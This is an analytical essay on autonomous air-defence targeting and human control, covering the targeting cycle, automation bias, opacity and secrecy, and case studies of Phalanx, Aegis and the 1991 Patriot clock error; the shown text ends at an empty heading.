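# Autonomous Targeting of Incoming Missiles and Drones and the Risks of Opaque Systems

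## How an incoming missile or drone is targeted, and what delegation means

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and stopping them before they strike. The weapons range from long-range missiles to rapid-fire guns on warships to small drones that ram other drones, but the steps, known as the targeting cycle, are much the same for each: detect an object, track it, identify it, rank it among the other threats, assign a weapon to it, fire, and check the result. Computers have done most of the calculating for decades. Some systems can complete the whole cycle, including firing, without a person approving each shot. US policy classes a weapon as an autonomous weapon system if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without such approval.

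Armed forces delegate targeting to machines because incoming weapons may be too fast or too numerous for people to deal with one by one. The danger is that the machine fires on a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and that the people responsible for it cannot tell how it selected that target or when it will fail again, a problem called opacity. How much opacity matters depends on which steps of targeting the machine performs, what conditions a person has set for it, and how much time anyone has to object.

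### One missile, step by step

Descriptions of the cycle differ mainly in how many steps they divide it into. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993), a plan for the US Navy, uses three (detect, control, engage). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that US joint doctrine has six for unplanned targets (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) splits the same work into 17 decisions for a simulation at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Seven steps are enough to follow a single anti-ship missile flying a few metres above the waves toward a warship.

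The ship's radar sends out pulses, and a computer searches the echoes for any that stand out from those of sea, rain and land. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. The distance at which it appears is roughly √(2kRh) for the radar antenna plus the same term for the missile, where h is the height of each, R is the radius of the Earth and k, about 4/3, allows for the bending of radio waves in air. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives 31.8 km for an antenna at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres; with the antenna at 20 metres, the distance is about 28 km. The radar can also miss the missile or show an object that is not there. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes 1997 sea trials of the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, a network that joins a ship's sensors to its weapons. During the trials, a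 layer of air trapped the radar energy near the surface, and echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to be nearby. An operator who knows the weather and the coast can recognise that such a picture may be wrong, but is unlikely to do so within a few seconds.

One echo gives a position and little else. The computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course, and predicts where the object will be next. The Ship Self-Defense System also scores each track for how likely it is to be real. The score is the logarithm of the average time, in hours, between false tracks of that quality, so a radar that starts a false track once in 24 hours gives each new track a score of log 24, or 1.38. Further detections raise the score and misses lower it. The computer can still create a track where there is no object, or two tracks for one object, which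 is a common fault when data from several sensors are combined. A person can have another ship or sensor check a track, but otherwise people contribute less to tracking than to any other step in the cycle.

Human operators can add most at identification, when a track is judged hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. The computer compares the track's speed, height, course and radio emissions with those of known types. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a radio query with a coded reply. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. An enemy may also imitate a civilian aircraft. The crew may know that an airline route crosses the area or that a friendly patrol is due back, but most of the evidence is inside the computer. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon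 Systems* (2019) describes a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian and approaches on what seems a hostile course, in a conflict where the enemy has faked such signals before. The operator has little time to decide and does not have the data.

Mistakes at this step are the most serious in the cycle. They can result in friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces), the shooting down of an airliner, or a failure to engage a real missile. Ousborne expected them to be more likely near land, where hostile tracks mix with dense commercial air traffic. Jones and colleagues observe that a fast missile is easier to distinguish from an airliner than a slow aircraft is, but its speed leaves less time to do so.

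Ranking threats is trivial when there is only one missile. In a raid, the computer estimates when each object will arrive, how close it will pass and what it endangers, and then assigns interceptors (the missiles, drones or projectiles that destroy incoming weapons) to tracks. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) classes the combined problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Working systems therefore take shortcuts. Many assign the best available weapon to the first threat and then move on to the next, which can leave no weapon in range of a later target. Human operators also miss the best plan in real attacks, and the same paper lists their experience, their view of the situation and their mental state among the reasons. A commander can still set a priority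 that no formula includes, such as which ship in the group must survive.

The assignment step also shows why designers care so much about seconds. A defence needs time to fire several shots at each missile, and any delay before the first shot leaves less time for the rest. Prengaman and colleagues calculate that if one engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against one target, stops a missile with probability p, then M engagements stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, and the chance of stopping all N missiles in a raid is that probability raised to the power N. If p is 0.7 and a raid has four missiles, one shot at each stops all four about 24% of the time, while three shots at each raise that to about 90%.

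At the firing step, the computer calculates where the interceptor and missile will meet, then either launches or displays a recommendation and waits for a person to decide. That person can hold fire because of something the sensors do not show, but can also wait too long. After a launch, the computer uses the sensors to check whether the track has vanished, slowed or broken up. It can mistake debris for a live missile and waste the ship's interceptors, or mistake a damaged missile for a destroyed one and let it through. Someone with a camera or a clear view of the sea can sometimes confirm the result faster than the radar can.

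### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for delegation describe a person's role in this cycle. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop ("operator-supervised" in US policy), the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes the first two by what happens when the person does nothing. The engagement halts with a human in the loop and goes ahead with a human on the loop. An operator who is too distracted or overwhelmed to act therefore prevents a shot in the first case and allows one in the second.

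Terms such as "in the loop" don't specify how much of the cycle is automatic. A system may automatically perform every step, including aiming the weapon, and still wait for a person's consent to fire. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, detects and tracks incoming rounds automatically, but an operator certifies the target before the gun fires. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites a former operator who described the job as pressing a button, with barely enough time to react. DiNapoli objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person must know or do, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop.

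Even a careful operator can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* predicts that if a system lists options with the best at the top, the user will study the list the first few times, then simply pick the top entry if it keeps turning out right. Time pressure will make this happen sooner. A supervisor on the loop who has two minutes and a good picture of the airspace may have more control than an approver in the loop who has only three seconds to decide whether to press a button.

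People can also exercise control hours or days before any missile appears. In 1993 Ousborne wanted crews near hostile coasts to manage their weapons through firing rules set in advance, because they could not expect to react to each threat in real time. Prengaman and colleagues give an example of such a rule for the Ship Self-Defense System. It applies to air tracks detected by radar and moving at 500 knots or more. It authorises two missiles and lets the missile launcher and the ship's gun fire automatically, while decoys require approval. Officers assign each rule to a sector around the ship and set the confidence required that a track is real. In a tense situation they may select a "sensitive" response, which fires sooner but with a slightly higher chance of error.

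Whoever fills in those entries makes decisions about the use of force. In the sample, the identity threshold is "unknown", so the system can engage a track it has not classed as hostile. The minimum speed excludes helicopters and most drones, but a jet airliner with a strong tailwind can exceed 500 knots, and the entries for height and closest approach, which could help to exclude it, are blank. A commander near a busy air route would want to fill them in or keep that sector on manual approval. The commander cannot judge the particular object that later meets the conditions, so the rule relies on a prediction about everything that will meet them, which is only as good as the knowledge of the airspace behind it. DiNapoli wants policy to count this work, and the design and testing that came before it, as part of human control. That seems right, as long as nobody treats it as equal to examining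 the actual target.

### Two time budgets

Two pieces of arithmetic show what pushes armed forces toward delegation. Both are illustrations and describe no particular system.

A sea-skimming missile that appears over the radar horizon at 28 km and flies at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, reaches the ship in about 90 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 33 seconds. Published figures are of the same order. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, allows less than a minute from detection to engagement. Prengaman and colleagues assumed a nearer horizon and a slightly faster missile, and calculated 20 seconds from horizon to impact. They estimated that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds.

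Those 15 seconds reduce the number of shots the crew can take. Suppose the ship's interceptors fly as fast as the 850-metre-per-second missile, and the crew fires one, sees the result and then fires the next. If the crew fires the first immediately, it meets the missile halfway, at 14 km, and the next two meet it at 7 km and 3.5 km. If someone first takes 15 seconds to decide, the missile covers almost 13 km in that time, and the crew gets two shots instead of three, meeting the missile at about 7.6 km and 3.8 km. At a 70% chance of a hit per shot, the missile's chance of getting through rises from about 3% to 9%. The slower missile covers only 4.5 of the 28 km in 15 seconds, so the crew can usually accept the delay.

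Incoming weapons can overwhelm an operator by their number, even if each one is slow. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. If forty drones arrive within five minutes and each needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention, together they need ten minutes, twice what one person has. Jones and colleagues list an Iranian drone, the Shahed-129, at 2.92 km a minute. At that speed a drone takes nearly ten minutes to cover 28 km, which would give an operator ample time to think if it were the only one.

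The two budgets support different kinds of delegation. Extra operators would not help the ship with 33 seconds, because the delay lies in a single human decision. If any step must be delegated there, it is firing, under conditions narrow enough that few harmless objects can meet them. Against the drones, a second operator halves the problem. Software also helps if it sorts the tracks, discards the birds, and groups the rest so that a person can approve ten at a time. With sensors that detect each drone five minutes before it arrives, one operator can finish the queue just as the last drone arrives, but with no time left to shoot it down. An argument for automatic fire based on supersonic missiles therefore does not apply to slow drones. Anyone who wants automatic fire against drones has to show that grouping, extra staff and better sensors would not be enough. Fast missiles in large numbers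 would combine both problems.

Prengaman and colleagues, who designed automatic fire, describe its drawback as the chance of a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention".

### What a simulation found about dividing the time

Jones and colleagues tried to work out which of their 17 decisions a defence could hand over to a computer. They rated each decision for the likelihood and consequence of an error, then assigned it a level on the ten-level automation scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 3 the computer narrows the options and the person chooses. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts without human input. They rated seven decisions as low risk, including collecting data,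 updating tracks and issuing orders, and assigned them level 10. They assigned level 3 to the two decisions they rated as high risk, which were checking whether friendly forces are too close and choosing how to attack.

The team had no open data on how long crews take to make each decision, so it estimated this from the time each threat leaves to respond. A Chinese drone that an early-warning radar detects far out allows 58.65 minutes, or 3.45 minutes per decision if divided equally. The team used this as the pace of unaided people. A hypersonic missile (one flying at more than five times the speed of sound) that a ship's radar detects late allows 1.51 minutes, or about five seconds per decision, which the team used as the pace of full automation. It assigned intermediate times to the levels of automation in between, then ran each scenario 1,000 times with small random variations.

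| Time available | Who decides | Runs in which the defence finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 58.65 minutes | People, for all 17 decisions | 100% |
| 9.72 minutes | People and computer, with levels set by risk | 0% |
| 9.72 minutes | The same, with six decisions automated further | 100% |
| 1.51 minutes | Computer, for all 17 decisions | 83.5% |

These percentages are outputs of a model, not measurements of people or machines. The human pace was derived from the same scenario in which the humans then scored 100%, rather than from timing a crew. The model has one threat, which flies straight at constant speed, and it assumes that the sensors always detect it and the interceptor always destroys it. Wrong identifications cannot occur, so the defense can lose only by being late, and automation can only help. The team also found that the observation stage affected the total time most, and called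 it a prime candidate for automation. But this result follows from the model's setup, because observation contains seven of the 17 decisions and the model gave each decision an equal share of the time.

In the middle rows of the table, where automation was set by risk alone, the defence lost all 1,000 runs, each time while it was still selecting an attack. To win, the team had to raise the automation of six decisions from levels between 3 and 7 to levels between 6 and 10. These included every decision it had rated as moderate or high risk: closeness to friendly forces, priority among targets, choice of attack, the attack itself and the order to attack again. A person who had chosen or approved an action could now, at best, veto it. The low-risk steps were already automatic, so no more time could be saved there. Jones and colleagues concluded that some threats may demand more automation than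 the limits on risk in military doctrine allow. The size of that conflict in practice depends on real decision times, which their model does not include.

### Three sources of opacity

Delegation would be easier to judge if the people responsible could understand the system they were delegating to. In air defence, three things may prevent this: software that has learned its own patterns, ordinary software too intricate for its users to understand, and official secrecy.

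Engineers train a neural network on many examples instead of writing out its rules. The training sets the numerical weights that turn an image or a radar return into a label such as "drone". In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two ways such a system can be opaque. It may be opaque in practice, because it has too many weights for anyone to examine or because a retrained version replaces it before a review ends. It may also be opaque in principle, when nobody, including its developers, can say what its inner layers represent.

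In their example, an object-recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a person must act on the flag, they check the video and no attack follows, but if the system is built into a weapon that fires by itself, the same error leads to an attack. Rules set in advance offer less protection here than with simpler systems, because a commander can write conditions only against mistakes that somebody can foresee.

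An engineer with enough time can trace any output of conventional code to its cause, but an operator at the console cannot do so in 20 seconds. The Ship Self-Defense System, for example, runs several predictions of a missile's path in parallel, each based on different assumptions, and adjusts its sensors' sensitivity in each region as the number of false alarms changes. DiNapoli describes a 2017 accident involving ordinary software on the bridge of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. Steering control passed inadvertently from one console to another, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. In its report, the Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the steering system had made their errors more likely.

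People disagree about how much users need to understand these weapons. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) points out that close-in weapons, the guns that form a ship's last defence, assess threats mainly by speed and heading and contain little or no AI. It argues that users need to know when the gun will work and when it will not, while explanations of its inner workings are mainly useful to designers and repairers. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, also distinguishes predictability (the system does what people expect) from understandability (it does so for reasons people can understand). Wood's argument is more convincing for a simple gun in familiar conditions, because a crew can learn that it shoots at fast objects coming toward the ship and can keep friendly aircraft off such courses. But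 to predict what a weapon will do in untested conditions, such as unusual weather that affects radar or a friendly jet returning on the wrong heading, someone has to know the rule it follows, and a learned model may have no rule that anyone can state.

A crew may know its firing rules by heart while secrecy keeps them from legislators, courts and the public. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes how governments place AI systems whose workings even their programmers cannot follow inside a national-security apparatus that outsiders already cannot see into. The two problems need different remedies, because better engineering would not reduce the secrecy and releasing more documents would not explain how the AI works. Secrecy also covers weapons without AI. Prengaman and colleagues published the error rates that the US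 naval community generally accepts for automatic ship defence, but only as multiples of a classified number, x. A false recommendation to the crew may occur once in x hours, a false automatic burst from the gun once in 10x hours, and a false automatic missile launch once in 100x hours. Without knowing x, an outsider cannot tell whether the Navy has accepted one mistaken launch a year or one in a century.

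## Phalanx and Aegis: automatic firing aboard warships

The US Navy first deployed Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at a missile by itself, aboard the carrier USS America in 1980, and warships have carried it since. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rotary cannon that shares a mount with its own radars and serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. American cruisers and destroyers also carry Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to guided missiles and can launch them without a person's approval. Supporters of automatic air defence cite this history as evidence that fully delegating the decision to fire is acceptable, but that depends on what the crews handed over and what else was flying near the ships at the time.

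### What a crew hands over to Phalanx

A single Phalanx mount carries out the whole targeting cycle. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists functions that other weapons usually divide among separate systems, from search and threat evaluation to kill assessment and ceasing fire. A search radar looks for moving objects. When it finds one, a second radar tracks it and measures its speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by motion. The computer then evaluates the threat mainly by speed and heading, as Wood noted of close-in guns in general. The gun fires if it is in automatic mode and the object is fast enough and heading toward the ship.

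The Phalanx radar tracks its own bullets as well as the target, and the computer moves the gun to close the gap between the bullets and the target, a method called closed-loop spotting. An ordinary gun computer predicts where the target will be and points the barrel there, but if wind or wear sends the shells wide, nothing corrects the error until someone notices. If the Phalanx's aim is off by two milliradians, its bullets pass three metres from a missile 1,500 metres away. The radar measures that gap, and the computer shifts the gun by two milliradians while it is still firing.

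Phalanx can fire continuously for only about 20 seconds before its magazine is empty. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists 989 rounds and a rate of 3,000 a minute for the early gun, and 1,550 rounds and 4,500 a minute for later models. A burst at the wrong object therefore also uses up ammunition that the ship may need moments later.

Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that the gun can fire on its own or under manual command. The crew chooses the mode. By switching to automatic, the crew accepts in advance every shot that the speed and course tests will allow until somebody switches back. Those tests do not identify who owns an aircraft, so the crew is predicting that nothing friendly or civilian will fly fast toward the ship at close range during that time. A crew alone in an empty sea can make that prediction with some confidence.

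A later version, Block 1B, added an infrared camera. It also has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX. The Navy wanted this capability to use against small boats, helicopters and light aircraft, and calls it "man-in-the-loop". The automatic mode still handled anti-ship missiles.

### Firing rules on an Aegis ship

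Aegis missiles reach far beyond gun range, into airspace where friendly and civilian aircraft may be flying, so speed and course alone are not enough to identify a target. The crew therefore loads rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, into the computer beforehand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a range of settings that move work from the crew to the computer.

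| Setting | What the computer does | What remains for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays each track's location, speed, IFF reply and radio emissions | Judge who it is and whether to fire |
| IFF doctrine | Sends IFF queries to aircraft within a chosen area | The same, with the replies already collected |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile by location, speed, course and IFF | Check the labels and decide whether to fire |
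| Drop-Track doctrine | Removes tracks that fit the criteria for clutter, such as weather | Choose the criteria |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Fire by hand |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Stop the engagement if it looks wrong |

The crew can switch on the IFF, identification and Drop-Track rules singly or together, and the combinations need as much thought as the individual rules. In an invented example, one rule labels as hostile any track that comes from the north at more than 400 knots and gives no IFF reply. Another, under Auto-Special, fires at hostile tracks within 20 miles. An officer might reasonably approve either rule alone. With both active, a friendly jet returning from the north at that speed with a broken transponder becomes a target, although nobody has judged it individually. Drop-Track can cause the opposite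 error by removing a real threat from the display, if the clutter criteria are loose enough to fit a small, slow drone.

The captain authorizes the use of these modes and can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. The detailed permissions are in standing orders, which the Navy does not normally publish. The captain remains responsible even after delegating. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter in December 2024, investigators blamed its commanding officer, Task & Purpose reported.

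Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each air track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. But the study also quotes a 1991 Navy training manual on what to do when an aircraft gives no correct IFF reply. According to the manual, the equipment may be faulty, and the crew should get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short, however, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows that instruction applies a fixed rule to an unidentified track, much as a computer would, so the human check is worth most when there is time to send someone to look.

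### Machine, settings or order

The best-known Phalanx accident began when an officer ordered the gun to fire too early. On 4 June 1996, during the RIMPAC naval exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri for gunnery practice. The ship's Phalanx hit the jet instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri rescued them. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* says that investigators first suspected a mechanical failure. The Japanese inquiry rejected that explanation. The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996) reported its findings that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had not noticed the mistake.

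The officer's mistake explains when the gun fired, and the gun's simplicity helps explain why it locked on to the jet. The jet and the target it was towing were flying the same course at 340 knots, so no test of speed and course could tell them apart. Only the distance between them could, and officials disagreed about that distance. The Americans put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, which would have left some 23 seconds between the two. A Japanese defence official said the tow cable was 100 metres long, which would have left a little over half a second. If he was right, the exercise was already dangerous before the officer made his mistake.

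Settings played a larger part in a friendly fire incident on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The frigate USS Jarrett was sailing two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship, and the Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst at it. About four rounds hit the Missouri, and one pierced a thin metal bulkhead and crossed a guest berth without hurting anyone.

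The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the burst to a gun that "malfunctioned", but identifies no defect. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass a speed test, so a technical fault or a threshold set too low is plausible. But the gun could fire only because the crew had left it in automatic with a friendly ship nearby. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts more of the blame on people. It places the burst not during the real missile attack, as the Department does, but during a second, false alarm that afternoon, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a launch.

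In October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx in an exercise off Virginia when projectiles or shrapnel killed an officer aboard the USS Iwo Jima and struck another sailor. The accident is hard to classify because the Navy's first statements identified the gun but gave no cause.

Leaving the gun off can kill more people than leaving it on. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew had put the Phalanx in "standby mode" about a minute before the first missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that Navy investigators soon narrowed their inquiry to the gun's status. The gun's setting was at fault here too, but the crew had a reason for caution. Iraq was not at war with the United States,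 and a gun in automatic mode might have fired on any fast aircraft that flew straight at the ship.

In 2013 a control team launched a target drone at the Aegis cruiser USS Chancellorsville and then ordered the drone to turn away, but it flew on. The ship's weapons system correctly recommended firing, but the crew ignored the recommendation, and the drone hit the ship, leaving two people with minor burns. The Navy mainly blamed equipment malfunctions, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, but the Navy's report also found that almost everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely. Aegis data was also correct in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes misread it and shot down an airliner.

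### The USS Gravely and the last mile

The clearest recent case for automatic fire comes from the Red Sea, where the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen fired late on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the interception and reported no injuries or damage. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four officials who said the missile came within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more. They also said the Gravely used its Phalanx, a first for the campaign. A defence official confirmed this to Military Times (2024) but declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile sooner.

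Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 fly at about 1,100 km/h, according to Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*. At that speed a missile covers its last nautical mile in six seconds, and would travel about 4.6 km in the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allowed for a manual decision. So someone on the Gravely must have decided earlier, either by putting the gun in automatic or by approving the shot while the missile was still kilometres away.

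Close calls like this are rare. The Maritime Executive counted the Gravely's as only the second time a Houthi weapon had come near enough for a coalition warship to use its guns. The first was on 9 January, when the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones. American ships have since faced heavier attacks. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the destroyer USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a deployment that included the 2026 fighting with Iran. But Osborn observes in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that few threats in the region have got through the outer layers to the close-in weapons. Most combat experience therefore concerns longer-range defences, where crews usually have more time.

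### The argument from long use

Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* presents a typical argument for automation. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's missile defence command, wants future systems to automatically identify a threat and select the weapon to defeat it, because drone swarms will soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. The article adds that the technology "isn't actually new", since the Navy has long relied on Phalanx to fire without human permission. It also concedes that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a collateral disaster.

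Phalanx has been at sea for more than four decades with few known accidents, and it probably saved lives on the Gravely. That record counts in its favor, but years of service are a poor measure of safety. Estimating how often the gun fires wrongly requires knowing how many hours crews have kept it in automatic, and how often friendly or civilian aircraft came close during those hours. A thousand hours in an empty sea would test the gun's electronics but not whether it would avoid firing on an airliner. There have also been too few successful engagements to establish the error rate. If a weapon made ten engagements without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 26%, because a weapon with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of producing the same record.

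Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reject the argument for a different reason. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied four that had been involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, decades of use made a reduced human role seem normal before anyone had openly debated it, as operators moved from active control to passive supervision, but did not show that this role was safe. Because Bode and Watts chose the four cases for their failures, the cases cannot show how often such systems fail, but they do show that a system with a long record can still give its operator a badly designed job.

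Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know the surrounding situation and be able to scrutinise its decisions. A Phalanx crew can meet the first two requirements. Nobody can scrutinise a decision in six seconds, so if the third applies to every shot, the requirement would rule out automatic fire when it is most needed. If examining the airspace before switching the gun on is enough, a crew in open water can meet it. The second reading seems better for last-second defence, but it makes compliance depend on the ship's surroundings.

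Phalanx's short range helped make those surroundings manageable. An object flying straight at a ship at missile speed from a mile or two away is very probably a missile, and a short-range gun endangers few others, although the Missouri was within reach of the Jarrett. Aegis missiles fly farther, so the Phalanx record is not evidence that Auto-Special is safe. A gun on land may have the same short range, but it fires over people. The Army's C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx, requires an operator to certify a target before the gun fires. Anyone who cites Phalanx as a precedent for automatic fire on land has to explain why the Army did not copy the Navy's practice.

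Where there is civil air traffic, the speed test is less useful against drones than against missiles. A missile at 300 metres per second is flying at about 580 knots, so a minimum of 300 knots would include it and exclude helicopters, light aircraft and landing airliners. The Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, flies at about 100 knots, while a landing airliner flies at roughly 140. Any minimum low enough to include the drone would also include the airliner, so a battery near an airport would need another way to distinguish them, such as height, flight plans, IFF or a camera.

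Learned identification could prevent some of the old mistakes. A network trained on images might well have told the Intruder from the target behind it. Even without machine learning, the cameras added to Phalanx after 1996 help crews avoid friendly fire, as The War Zone points out. But with learned identification, crews would lose the fixed rule that lets them keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's way. Each retraining may also change the network's errors, so years of safe use with one version are weaker evidence that the next is safe.

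The last condition was a crew aboard. Sailors know which friendly aircraft are due back, can turn the gun off when one approaches, and are the people the missile would kill. A crewed battery on land could keep much of this if its operators knew what was flying nearby. If the battery were unattended, nearby passengers and residents would bear the risk of a false shot, with no operator there to prevent it and no say in when the weapon was switched on.

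## Patriot: the 1991 clock error and the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main missile system for defending troops, bases and cities against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has one radar, a control van and eight launchers. A headquarters called the Information Coordination Center directs a battalion's six or so batteries. Like an Aegis ship, a battery can be set to fire only if an operator approves each engagement (the Army calls this semi-automatic mode) or to fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode).

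In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage a ballistic missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Published investigations of these failures show what the computer did, what the crews could know, and how much an operator could have changed.

### A tenth of a second in binary

The missile that struck a barracks near Dhahran on 25 February 1991 was a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile that flew at about five times the speed of sound. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the computer stored the time since its last restart as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a missile's position, it had to convert that number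 into seconds with a fractional part, but its 1970s design could hold only 24 binary digits at a time.

One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with 0011 repeating forever. A computer has to cut the number off somewhere, which makes it slightly too small. GAO's error figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, so the clock lost about 0.0000000954 seconds at every tick. After 100 hours it had ticked 3,600,000 times and lost about 0.343 seconds.

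GAO calculated how the error grew and how far it moved the area in which the radar looked for a Scud.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A clock error of a third of a second was enough for Patriot to lose a Scud because the system confirms a target by predicting where it will be next. When the radar first searches, the computer processes echoes from the whole beam. If one looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of detection to predict its next position. It then processes only echoes from the area around that position, called the range gate, and an echo there confirms the Scud.

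The clock error moved the gate by roughly the error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere in its report, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres instead of 687, but either distance was far too large. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours, so the limit came at about 20 hours, when the gate was 137 metres off. (Two clock readings with the same error would give the correct interval between them, and GAO does not explain why the errors failed to cancel.)

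Alpha Battery, which guarded Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its computer looked for the Scud in the wrong place and so had no confirmed target. No Patriots were fired, and the explosion killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Requiring a person to approve each shot would have made no difference, because the computer proposed no shot to approve.

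### What the crew could have seen

Patriot's screens showed the objects that the radar had detected, but GAO describes nothing on them that would have warned a crew that the clock was slow or the gate was in the wrong place. The system had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders refused to attach them for fear of causing a shutdown. The Israelis used them, which is how the Army learned of the fault. The crew at Dhahran had only the number of hours since the last restart as a sign of trouble, and that would have helped only if someone had told them the limit on running time.

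The Army had the figures to work out that limit. It received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and the shift grew in proportion to running time, so 20% after eight hours meant 50% after 20. But officials assumed that no other users ran the system for eight hours continuously. They released corrected software on 16 February without calculating when the old version would stop working. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours when the attack came, so its last restart was also around 21 February.

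Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every eight hours would have been enough to prevent the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

GAO's staff confirmed the fault by reading the program. The crew had neither the program nor the measurements, so even this ordinary software was opaque to them. They could not have learned of the fault from earlier use. The designers had expected Patriot to face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Against such an aircraft, the clock error after eight hours would have shifted the gate by about 18 metres. The same code became dangerous when the Army used it against a faster target and left it running for days.

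### How automatic mode became the default

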